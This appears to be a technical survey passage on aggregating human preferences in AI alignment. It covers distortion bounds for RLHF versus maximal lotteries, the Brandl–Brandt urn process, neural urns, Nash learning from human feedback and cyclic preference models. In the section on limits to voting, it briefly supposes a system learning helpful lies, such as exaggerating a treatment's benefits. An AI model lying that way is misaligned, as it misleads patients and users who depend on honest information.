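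### How much welfare a rule can lose

Comparisons show which option people prefer, but little about how much they gain from it. Distortion measures how much average utility a voting rule can lose because of this missing information. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any choice could have achieved to the average utility of the rule's choice. With a distortion of 2, the rule's choice gives half the highest possible average utility in the worst case.

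Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for rules used in AI training. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The model multiplies the gap between the two answers' utilities by a number k, so a person with a higher k chooses the better answer more reliably. If the utilities are 1 and 0, a person chooses the better answer 73% of the time when k = 1 and more than 99% of the time when k = 5.

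Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose k = 5 and 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The 20% almost always choose A, and the 80% choose it about 38% of the time because they hardly care about the difference. A therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons with each other answer. The other answers also tie with one another, so no rule can distinguish A from the rest, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. With many answers, every rule has some arrangement of the utilities for which it will almost certainly miss A and lose about 60% of the possible average utility.

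In general, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound, so in the worst case no rule does better on such data. The proof puts straight lines above and below the curved relationship between utility and choice. With k = 5, the amount by which the lottery's win rate against the best answer exceeds one half is at most

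1.25 × (lottery's average utility) − 0.493 × (best answer's average utility)

A maximal lottery doesn't lose on average to any answer, so this expression can't be negative. The best answer's average utility is therefore at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times the lottery's. The corresponding proof for Borda uses the approximation twice, so its bound is weaker: the square of this figure, about 6.4.

Developers also limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point, and this matters a great deal for RLHF. These are the bounds for large k:

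| Rule | Without a limit on movement | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee from one comparison per person | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Maximal lottery | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF (Borda) | Between about k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential result comes from a case in which one popular answer appears in nearly all the comparisons. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two rarer answers in the wrong order. The starting language model almost never gives the popular answer, and the limit prevents training from changing that, so RLHF has to choose between the two rarer answers using the reward model's incorrect ranking. This case relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the model normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be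 when the two match.

The bounds require utilities to have a fixed range. Without one, Procaccia and colleagues prove, estimates of the average reward can be wrong by any amount, even with two people, two answers and unlimited data. It is also debatable whether a utility of 1 represents the same benefit for different people, and a developer who rejects such comparisons has no reason to choose a rule by its distortion. For other developers, the bounds are a reason to prefer maximal lotteries when choices are reliable and the data come from strangers who each answer once. If k is near 1, the guarantees are close (1.08 for maximal lotteries and 1.17 for Borda without a limit on movement), so the choice should probably rest on other considerations.

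A voting rule can do well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this by giving different lotteries to users in different groups, which may overlap. Its algorithm ensures that no single lottery has much of an advantage over the assigned ones within any group. With enough data, each group gets the same distortion bound that maximal lotteries give the whole population. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which trains towards one maximal lottery for everyone. The developer has to know each user's groups, and the method doesn't help when everyone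 must share one decision.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) addresses minority preferences more directly by training the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. In one experiment, one group preferred positive sentiment and the other preferred brevity. The trained model wrote answers that were both highly positive and short, which served both the majority and the minority. But these two preferences are easy to combine, and the problem is harder when one group's gain is another's loss.

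In the 60–40 example, suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Always choosing A maximizes average utility but leaves the minority with nothing. The max-min solution chooses A 47% of the time and B 53% of the time, so each group gets an expected utility of 0.53. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.53, a loss that many people would consider fair.

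This calculation doesn't depend on group sizes, so the solution would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population, and the average utility would then fall from 0.99 to 0.53. The result does depend on how the developer divides people into groups, because a person whose needs differ from those of their group gets no protection. Someone also has to decide what counts as being badly off. Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so the developer could add 10 to all of one group's scores and make a different group the worst off.

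### One set of possible outcomes

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that a developer can express several of these aims as choices from the same set, even though they look like competing algorithms. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A system's impact is then a short list of numbers, one for each feature, that measure how far its decisions lean towards that feature on average across the questions it will face. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, weighted by how much that person cares about each feature.

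Suppose a chatbot can lean towards short answers by an amount x and towards warm ones by an amount y, each between −1 and 1, so the possible impacts (x, y) form a square. Eva mainly wants short answers, so her welfare is x − 0.2y, and Finn mainly wants warm ones, so his is −0.4x + y.

| Aim | x | y | Eva's welfare | Finn's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
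| Highest welfare for the worst off | 0.86 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Let a randomly chosen person decide | 0 (average) | 0 (average) | 0 | 0 |

The random method does badly because it misses a good compromise, in which each person concedes what they care less about. But it gives nobody a reason to lie. If the developer instead maximizes average welfare, Eva can claim that her weight on warmth is −2 rather than −0.2. The system then becomes short and cold, which raises her welfare to 1.2 and lowers Finn's to −1.4.

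Ordinary RLHF is closer to the random method than it appears. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training questions match those the model is asked in use, a model that follows the pooled Bradley–Terry probabilities has the same average impact as asking a random labeller to answer each question. This result applies to the model before further training exaggerates small differences in reward.

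A developer can also maximize average welfare while setting a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, maximizing average welfare, using RLHF and letting a random person decide each left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Minimums removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of the loss.

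The framework makes the trade-off visible, but it doesn't settle who should choose the minimums. It also can't account for anything the features leave out, so it can't protect someone like Dana, whose main wish is missing from them.

### Limits on what a vote may decide

Using any of these rules means accepting that people's preferences should decide the matter. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject this for some questions. They propose that AI systems should be as competent as possible within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which popular support could not override. People's preferences would still determine language, style and the many value trade-offs that fall within those limits.

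Their main argument is that votes on answers reward the wrong things. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they judge individual answers they tend to prefer agreement to correction. They also share misconceptions. In surveys, for example, typical respondents in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. Averaging over more people would not correct an error that most of them make, and neither Borda nor a maximal lottery distinguishes shared errors from shared values.

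Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint because a system that weighed it against good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. Under this constraint, a system could still write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial.

One objection to limits is that whoever sets them can impose their own values without a vote. This objection seems weak for accuracy about vaccination rates, which developers can check against evidence. It is stronger for lawfulness, because some laws are unjust and some governments require AI systems to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that a developer facing such a requirement may have to obey or leave the market. Many disputes also mix facts with values, and a developer could use a limit on inaccuracy to exclude opinions they dislike.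 A narrow, published list of limits, with reasons and a way to challenge them, would reduce this danger.

A developer who uses Borda should remove forbidden answers before fitting the reward model. Suppose C in the 60–40 example contains a fabricated quotation. If the developer fits the model first and blocks C afterwards, B still ranks above A because its score still includes its wins over C. If the developer removes C first, A wins. A maximal lottery chooses A in either case.

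## Run the rule on comparisons as they arrive

Halpern and colleagues describe a linear program for a maximal lottery that needs a fixed list of answers and the majority margin between every pair. A live system seldom starts with these margins. Its users arrive one at a time, each may answer only one question, and the list of answers keeps changing. The developer could save every comparison and rerun the program each night, or use a procedure that approaches the lottery as comparisons come in.

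### The urn process

Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making*, describe a procedure of the second kind that needs nothing more than an urn full of balls. Each ball carries the label of one option, and the starting mixture doesn't matter. Each round goes as follows:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls at random.
2. The voter picks the option they prefer, and it becomes the decision for that round.
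3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back. If the two labels already match, nothing changes.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability r called the mutation rate, someone draws one ball and relabels it with an option chosen at random from the whole list.

In a chatbot, each user question could be a round. The system draws two answers from the urn, shows both if they differ, and records which one the user chooses. Users don't have to rank all the answers. A user who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, but one who also cares about later rounds may gain by lying, because each choice affects what the urn will contain.

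Relabelling the losing ball is essential. Brandl and Brandt point out that if the urn starts with equal numbers of each label and nobody relabels anything, each option wins in proportion to its Borda score. If the voter instead adds a ball for the winner and leaves the losing ball unchanged, the proportions never settle. In another variant, everyone votes on each pair and the majority's choice replaces the other. The size of the majority has no effect, so the three options in any three-way cycle each end up with a third of the balls.

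### Why the balls move towards a maximal lottery

Let x(a) be option a's share of the balls and M(a,b) the majority margin of a over b. The voter draws one a and one b with probability 2x(a)x(b), because either can come first. Option a then gains a ball if the voter prefers a and loses one if the voter prefers b, so its average change from such a draw is M(a,b). Adding up over all possible opponents gives the expected change in the number of a's balls per round, without mutation:

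2x(a) × sum over b of x(b)M(a,b)

Take the cycle from the discussion of voting rules, where A's margin over B is 0.30, B's over C is 0.50, and C's over A is 0.20. With equal shares, the expected changes are

A: 2/9 × (0.30 − 0.20) = +0.022 balls per round

B: 2/9 × (0.50 − 0.30) = +0.044

C: 2/9 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.067

B grows fastest at first because, when the shares are equal, the formula ranks the options by Borda score. But B wins mainly against C, and as C's share falls, A is compared less often with the only option that beats it and takes balls from B. Once A is common, C recovers by taking balls from A. All three changes are zero when the shares are 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, which is the maximal lottery.

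Biologists know this formula as the replicator equation, in which a species' share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. In the urn, an option's fitness is its average margin against a randomly drawn ball. The average fitness is always zero because one option gains a ball only when another loses one. In the extended version of their paper, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), Brandl and Brandt treat the urn as a random approximation to this smooth process, where N rounds in an urn of N balls count as one unit of time.

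Without mutation, the smooth process circles the lottery and never reaches it. Starting from equal shares in the example, A's share swings between about 32% and 68%. A circuit takes roughly 18 rounds per ball, or 18,000 rounds with 1,000 balls. The average shares over time still approach the lottery. The equation implies that the logarithm of x(a) grows at the rate 2 × sum of x(b)M(a,b). Since A's share only goes back and forth, its logarithm has no overall trend, so the average of that sum approaches zero. The same is true of B and C, and the only shares that make all three sums zero are the lottery's 50%, 20% and 30%.

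The proportions in a real urn can't circle forever, because chance eventually removes an option's last ball. Without mutation, that option is gone for good, and eventually every ball carries the same label. Mutation brings lost options back. It adds r × (1/d − x(a)) to the expected change, where d is the number of options, and multiplies the voting part by 1 − r. In the smooth process, this turns the circles into an inward spiral. It also moves the balance point slightly, so with r = 0.04 the example settles at about 51% A, 21% B and 28% C.

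### What the theorem guarantees

Brandl and Brandt's main theorem applies to the real urn, with its random draws. Suppose the developer chooses a tolerance δ for the distance between the urn's shares and the lottery (the sum of the differences across all options) and a share τ of rounds that may fall outside it. For every mutation rate r below some limit, there is a maximal lottery and a minimum number of balls such that any urn at least that large will, with probability 1, be within δ of the lottery in at least 1 − τ of the rounds in the long run, whatever its starting mixture. The winning options follow nearly the same distribution as the balls.

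This is a stronger result than convergence of the average, because it limits how often the urn can stray. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the chance of being within δ at round n:

1 − τ − e^(−⌊Cn⌋)

where ⌊Cn⌋ is Cn rounded down. C is positive, but the theorem doesn't specify its size, and Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that an acceptably low risk of bad decisions may require an excessive number of rounds.

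The developer has to set the mutation rate r first and then make the urn large enough for it. If r is too small for the number of balls, the urn fills up with one label, stays that way for a long time, and then probably fills up with another. When there is a Condorcet winner among d options, one condition in the proof requires at least 2d(1 − r)/r balls. At r = 0.02, that is 294 balls for three options and 98,000 for 1,000. The condition is conservative. In a simulation with three options, r = 0.02 and only 50 balls, the Condorcet winner held at least 90% of the urn from round 177 on, except in three rounds. By round 177, the process had consulted only 160 of the 900 voters. The run could have gone identically with nine million voters divided in the same way.

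Cycles take longer. For a symmetrical cycle of three options, Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls, a mutation rate of 0.04 and 500,000 rounds. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandt (2022) ran a four-option example for ten million rounds with 50,000 balls. For lists this short, a developer who saves the comparisons needs far fewer of them. With 10,000 answers to each of the three pairs in the 50–20–30 example, the developer would know every margin with a standard error of about 0.01, and the linear program would then give A's probability to within about one percentage point. The urn makes more sense when the list is long, since hopeless options soon drop out of the comparisons, or when the developer doesn't want to keep a record of who chose what.

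The theorem also assumes that every voter is equally likely to be drawn. If the urn takes votes from whoever turns up, the most active users get more votes. Unless the developer limits how often each person votes, the urn will approach the maximal lottery for a population in which people are weighted by how often they visit.

### When voters change their minds

Brandl and Brandt list flexibility as an advantage of the urn. Voters may arrive, leave or change their preferences, and the options may change too. The process works from any starting mixture, so it can continue from the urn left over from last month's preferences. They conclude that if only a small fraction of voters changes between rounds, the urn will follow a maximal lottery of the current preferences most of the time.

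This reasoning is plausible, but the theorem itself covers only fixed preferences, and "small" depends on the size of the urn. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and overnight the proportions reverse. The expected changes above give the following delays:

| Balls | Mutation rate | B's balls before the change | Rounds until B has half the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 57 | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 11 | 4,200 |
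| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 6,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 110 | 42,000 |

Ten times as many balls makes the delay ten times as long, because each vote changes only one ball. The mutation rate has less influence. Mutation keeps a few balls for losing options in the urn, and B's growth starts from these after a change. The third row understates the delay, since an urn that holds one B ball on average often holds none, and B can't grow until a mutation adds one. In the second row, the voter compares two different options in only about 1,000 of the 4,200 rounds. In the others, the voter draws two balls with the same label, so the round gives no information about the change.

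A small urn with a high mutation rate follows changes quickly but is less accurate. With r = 0.1, nearly 6% of the balls carry the less popular label even when preferences are stable. Choosing the urn size and mutation rate is harder in a cycle, because mutation also damps the swings. Near the balance point of the 50–20–30 example, a deviation shrinks by about two-thirds in 0.8N/r rounds, while chance keeps A's share varying with a standard deviation of roughly 0.45/√(Nr). With 1,000 balls and r = 0.04, these are about 20,000 rounds and 7 percentage points. Using 5,000 balls cuts the variation to 3 points but takes 100,000 rounds. Lowering r to 0.01 with 1,000 balls increases both the recovery time and the variation, and improves only the small shift in the balance point. If preferences move noticeably within 20,000 comparisons, no setting of the urn will give an accurate lottery in that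 cycle.

The lottery can also change much faster than people's opinions. Suppose support for C over A falls from 60% to 51% while the other margins stay the same. B's probability drops from 20% to 2%, although nobody has changed their mind about B. If support for C then falls to 49%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps from 61% to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives a similar example with two groups of users who speak different languages. A small change in the mixture of the groups changes the lottery considerably, even though every majority preference stays the same. The paper proposes choosing a lottery with the best worst-case guarantee over a range of plausible mixtures.

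The urn can't follow such jumps, but the delay does little harm when they come from a near-tie. If 51% of people prefer A to B and r = 0.02, the urn settles at about 81% A instead of 100%. The wrong answer, B, then appears fairly often, but almost as many people prefer B as prefer A.

Research on dueling bandits (algorithms that choose which two options to show next) treats changing preferences more formally. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) measures change in two ways. One counts the rounds in which any pairwise preference changes, and the other adds up the largest change in each round. A sudden reversal from 73–27 to 27–73 counts as one change with a total of 0.46. If the same shift happens evenly over 1,000 rounds, it counts as 1,000 changes with the same total. *ANACONDA* (2022) compares an algorithm's choices in each round with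 the best option under that round's preferences. This is the right standard for a system meant to keep up with people, because an option that was best on average over the whole period may suit nobody now. But *ANACONDA* assumes a Condorcet winner in every round, so it doesn't cover cycles. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) targets a version of the Borda winner instead. Brandl and Brandt give no comparable guarantee for the urn.

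One of their own examples shows another difficulty. They suggest using the urn to choose songs for a radio station, and note that the songs already played may change listeners' preferences. They count it as an advantage that such changes immediately affect what the station plays next, but a developer who wants to know what listeners would have liked without hearing those songs should count it as a problem.

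### A neural network in place of the urn

An urn gives everybody the same lottery. A developer could give different kinds of user different lotteries by keeping one urn per group, but most groups would be too small to supply the thousands of comparisons required. Heymann, a researcher at the advertising company Criteo, published the neural urn method in March 2025. It uses a single network for everyone, which computes a number of balls for each option from a user's features, φ(u).

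Heymann's objective is to find the policy π (a rule that chooses an option, possibly at random, from the user's features) that maximizes

minimum over π′ of P( π(φ(u)) ≥ᵤ π′(φ(u)) )

where ≥ᵤ means "user u likes it at least as much as". The rival policy π′ is whichever one does best against π, and it sees the same features. So π should do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. When users fall into groups with identical features, the rival can attack each group separately, and the best defence is each group's own maximal lottery.

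The choice of features therefore determines who counts as a minority. In the college example, the low-income students have their own lottery, and so get the answer about grants, only if φ includes family income.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a user at random and feed their features to the network. Suppose it returns 50 balls for A, 20 for B and 30 for C.
2. Draw two options in proportion to these numbers, say A and C, and ask the user which they prefer.
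3. Write down what an urn would contain next. If the user prefers C, the target is 49, 20 and 31. If a count would fall below zero, the target is zero.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target, which here is (50 − 49)² + (30 − 31)² = 2.
5. With a small probability, make a further adjustment for mutation. Take one ball from an option drawn in proportion to the counts and give one to an option drawn uniformly from the list.

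Heymann trains a network towards the next state of the process, an idea adapted from earlier work on neural replicator dynamics. If the features only indicate which group a user belongs to, the method is close to running a separate urn for each group. With richer features, one user's answer also changes the output for similar users. The method can therefore work with few answers from each person, but it can also apply a majority's taste to similar users who don't share it.

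The learning rate in step 4 affects how fast the network responds. If the network were a plain table of counts and its learning rate were 0.05, one adjustment would move a tenth of a ball, and 100 balls would respond as slowly as an ordinary urn of 1,000. A developer who wants the method to follow changing preferences therefore has to tune the learning rate together with the number of balls and the mutation rate.

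The last layer of Heymann's network replaces negative outputs with zero, which could interfere with mutation. When an output is stuck at zero, the squared-error step sends no correction back through it, so the occasional extra ball may fail to revive an option that has vanished. This would matter most after preferences change, when a formerly hopeless option should return. A softmax layer, which Heymann mentions as an alternative, would lessen this problem because it turns outputs into positive probabilities.

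When preferences form a cycle, the network's output swings, as the urn's contents do. Heymann removes the swings by distillation, which here means training a second network to imitate the first one's average output. During the main run, the developer records each user's features and the shares the first network gave at that moment. The second network learns to predict the shares from the features. Its training penalty is lowest when it predicts the average shares for those features, so if A's share swings around 50% for a certain kind of user, the second network learns to give 50%.

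Distillation assumes that preferences stayed the same during the recording. If everyone preferred A for the first half and B for the second, the second network would give each about half the probability, although nobody prefers A any longer. The recording has to be long enough to include whole cycles but short enough to leave out old opinions, and there may be no length that does both. The developer can still tell a cycle from a change in preferences by watching people's answers rather than the shares. The proportion of people who choose A over B stays the same in a cycle, even as the shares swing, but moves when preferences change.

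### What the simulations tested

Heymann tested the method on simulated users. Each user and each option was a point on a plane, and users always preferred the nearer of two options. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and received only the grid square a user was in, not their exact position. Users in the same square could therefore disagree, and their majorities could form cycles. Because the list of options was short, Heymann could compute the exact maximal lottery for each square by linear programming and use it as an opponent.

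After distillation, the neural urn method won 50% of comparisons against these lotteries in each of the five reported cases. Against Borda winners, it won 62%, 75%, 76%, 76% and 78%.

Fifty percent is the best possible result against a maximal lottery, which by definition never loses on average. Where a square has a Condorcet winner, reaching 50% is good evidence that the method found it, since any other choice would lose. In a cycle, 50% is much weaker evidence, because a poor method can also reach it. Always choosing A in the 50–20–30 example ties with the lottery but would lose 40% to 60% against always choosing C. A better test would search for the method's strongest rival, as the objective requires.

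The results against Borda winners don't show that users were better off. The win rate is what a maximal lottery maximizes, so a good approximation to one should beat or tie with a Borda winner on any data. In this simulation, Heymann could also have compared how far users were from the options they received, which might have favoured Borda. The results also don't show how much of the advantage comes from the voting rule. Heymann computed Borda winners both for all users together and for each square, but doesn't specify which kind was used in the reported comparison. Most users in a small square probably agree on the best option, so the two rules would often choose the same one and tie. Win rates around 75% suggest that the opponent was a single Borda winner for everybody, in which case much of the gain came from giving different users different options.

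*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, September 2025) adds a second simulation. The network could tell two groups of voters apart but not the voters within each group. In one group, a reward model would not choose the option that a majority prefers. The network's probabilities matched the exact maximal lotteries for both groups, which is more direct evidence than a 50% win rate. This is still only one small example, and Heymann again left testing at scale to future work.

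These experiments show that a small network can learn approximately the right lotteries when preferences are fixed, the features are informative and the list of options is short. Neither paper used answers from real people or trained a language model, and preferences didn't change during either simulation. Heymann also doesn't know how many comparisons the method needs in general. The method inherits the good properties of the maximal lottery only loosely, because, as Brandl and Brandt note, an approximate lottery satisfies only approximate versions of them. With mutation, even an option that everyone rejects keeps a small probability, so forbidden answers have to come off the list here too.

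The method assumes that each user has a fixed ordering of the options, but the later paper mentions that it could also allow for people who answer inconsistently. The urn's theorem supports this because it depends only on how often each option wins. If every answer had a 20% chance of being reversed, all the margins would shrink to 60% of their original values. The lottery would stay the same, but the urn would move more slowly. However, people reverse themselves more often on close questions. If only the choices between C and A were that noisy, C's margin would shrink from 0.20 to 0.12 and the lottery would change from 50–20–30 to about 54–13–33. The lottery would then reflect people's mistakes as well as their preferences, and running the method for longer wouldn't correct this.

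The biggest obstacle to using the method in a chatbot is that the network needs a separate output for every option. That works for a shop with a fixed catalogue, but nobody can list all the answers a chatbot might write. Heymann suggests the network could generate an answer instead of returning counts, but hasn't built this.

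## Train a language model to the chosen rule

Nobody can list all the answers a chatbot might write, but a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it is a lottery over answers. A developer who has chosen maximal lotteries as the rule can train the model until its probabilities approximate a maximal lottery.

### From a reward model to a preference model

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model. This model takes a prompt and two answers, y and z, and predicts P(y, z), the share of people who prefer y to z. The developer can start with an ordinary language model, prompted to pick the better answer, and then train it on the same human comparisons used for a reward model.

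A reward model gives each answer one score, so its predictions can't form a cycle. A preference model makes a separate prediction for each pair, so it can learn a cycle in which 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Its predictions also depend less on which answers are in the dataset. In the 60–40 example, where adding C reversed the reward model's ranking, a preference model with enough data predicts that 60% of people prefer A to B whether or not the dataset includes C.

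As in the neural urn method, training then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival:

maximum over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π, π′)

where P(π, π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. Every policy ties with itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. A solution is a policy that no other policy beats. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, hence the name Nash learning from human feedback.

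Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution is the maximal lottery. If a tie counts as half a win, then

win rate = 1/2 + (majority margin) / 2

so the policy with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin. The result still holds if the dataset records only choices, provided that people with no preference choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever answer comes first, the developer has to shuffle the order. Halpern and colleagues add that the match is exact only for a fixed prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for leaving the starting model.

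With so many possible answers, a single answer rarely beats all the others. A summary of the French Revolution, for example, can nearly always be improved slightly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest aiming for the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which each member beats every answer outside the group. A maximal lottery only picks answers from this set.

### One round of self-play

In practice, the rival policy is usually the model itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used an existing self-play algorithm that works like this for a single prompt:

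1. The current model writes several answers. Suppose it writes A twice, B once and C once.
2. The algorithm compares each answer with the other three and averages the results. An A ties with its copy (0.5), gets 0.65 against B and 0.40 against C, so its reward is 0.517. B and C each get 0.483.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.
4. The adjusted model writes the next batch.

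Here, an answer's reward depends on what else the model currently writes, whereas in ordinary RLHF it stays the same throughout policy training. For example, C's reward rises as the model writes A more often, because C beats A.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give the ideal form of the update:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(η × w(y))

where w(y) is y's win rate against the current model and η is the step size. If the model starts with a third for each answer, the win rates are 51.7% for A, 53.3% for B and 45% for C. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 33.9%, 34.4% and 31.7%.

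B gains most at first, for the same reason it did in the urn. The probabilities also circle the lottery, as the urn's shares do, and the swings can grow if the step size is fixed. The average over many rounds still approaches the lottery, so the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the versions of the model it has produced. This is impractical for a large model because the developer would have to store every version.

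### What the penalty for leaving the starting model changes

Developers who use Nash learning usually penalize both players for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues write the new payoff as

P(π, π′) − τ × KL(π, start) + τ × KL(π′, start)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, and the penalty damps the swings, much as mutation does in the urn.

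Munos and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Nash-MD, where the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove that the last version of the policy converges to the equilibrium, so earlier versions needn't be kept. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each answer, which a neural network doesn't do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes policies with shared parameters and proves that simple self-play converges with high probability. It also finds a possible limit to the method's stability and proposes a stabilized version.

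The penalty also changes what the model ends up doing. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the starting model gives A only 10% of the time. Whatever the opponent does, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's, and the equilibrium works out as

odds of A = (starting odds of A) × e^(0.1/τ)

| Strength of the penalty, τ | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 94% |
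| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

With τ = 0.1, the model mostly gives the answer that a majority rejects. If people split evenly between A and B, the model keeps its starting proportions at every value of τ.

The starting model therefore affects the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a language model before fine-tuning to a voting rule that picks a person at random and does what that person wants, with people who wrote more of the training text more likely to be picked. On this view, a strong penalty gives those people's preferences extra weight.

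### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested self-play against standard RLHF on Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. They asked the model for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they drew 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population.

| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 60% rank blue, red, green; 40% rank red, green, blue | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
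| The same people, without green | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | Green every time | About 33% each |

The top row repeats the 60–40 example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. RLHF chose the Borda winner there, as expected. In the cycle, green won by chance.

These results confirm the theory under very favourable conditions. The self-play model got its payoffs directly from the shares of voters in the dataset, so errors from a preference model couldn't affect its training. The team also filled 10% of each training batch with an even sample of the three colour words, which kept any option from disappearing, but a chatbot developer can't sample evenly from all possible answers. Neither method had a penalty, which would have made RLHF divide its answers between red and blue more evenly.

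Some evidence comes from real preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Munos and colleagues, preference models agreed with human ratings of text summaries more often than reward models did, and Nash-MD produced better summaries than RLHF. But another language model judged which summaries were better, so this doesn't show that a varied group of people would prefer Nash-MD's.

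### Training on preferences that stay with their owners

Self-play normally runs in one data centre, on comparisons that one company has collected. *EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) describes how many contributors could train one shared model using their own computers, questions and preferences.

Ordinary training makes this difficult because the computers have to exchange huge tables of numbers at every step. With evolution strategies, each computer instead makes a small random change to the model, tests the changed version, and reports a single score. The shared model then moves towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version whose random changes are simple enough to use on models with billions of parameters and perform almost as well as more complicated ones.

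The voting rule depends on what each contributor's reported number measures. If contributors report +1 when they prefer the changed model's answer and −1 when they don't, the reports add up to a Borda score. In Lamerton and colleagues' version, they instead report the loss from Online IPO. The proximal-point paper shows that this training method is equivalent to simple self-play, so the shared model moves towards a maximal lottery. This version did better than the ±1 version in three small experiments, which covered cycles, irrelevant options and answers longer than one word.

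The experiments don't address who gets to contribute. A contributor with ten computers could report ten times as often as someone with one, and nobody else can check whether the reported preferences are sincere. An organizer would probably need to limit each person's contributions, as with the urn.

### Separating rankings from cycles

Preference models are expensive when there are many answers to compare. Ranking 16 answers means running the model on 120 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only 16 scores. Huang and colleagues keep the lower cost by giving each answer a reward r and a short list of numbers v. The score for y against z is

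s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + c(v(y), v(z))

and the predicted share who prefer y is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The rewards produce a ranking, and the function c adds cycles.

In the simplest case, v is a direction on a circle, and c is the sine of the angle from y to z. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° and have equal rewards, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 70% of the vote. If we add an answer D that everyone likes better, with a reward 2 higher, it gets at least 73% against each of the others, because c can't go below −1. An earlier model that used only the v part could represent cycles, but in this example D couldn't beat all three from any position on the circle.

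Huang and colleagues trained their model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested whether it could pick the best of four answers. Built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley–Terry and 70.08% for the earlier cyclic model. Built on a smaller Gemma model, it scored 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and at best 56.4% for the earlier cyclic model. The gains are small, and the test includes mathematics and factual accuracy, where cycles in people's values should hardly matter. To keep the ranking and cyclic parts separate, the lists of numbers should average to zero, but in the Gemma version they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part had probably learned some of the ranking.

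They also changed the self-play game over time. In round t, their algorithm multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the model learns general quality before the cycles. After three rounds of training on the smaller model's preferences, the trained model won 46.8% of comparisons on a set of hard prompts, judged by OpenAI's GPT models, compared with 40.9% for self-play with a Bradley–Terry model.

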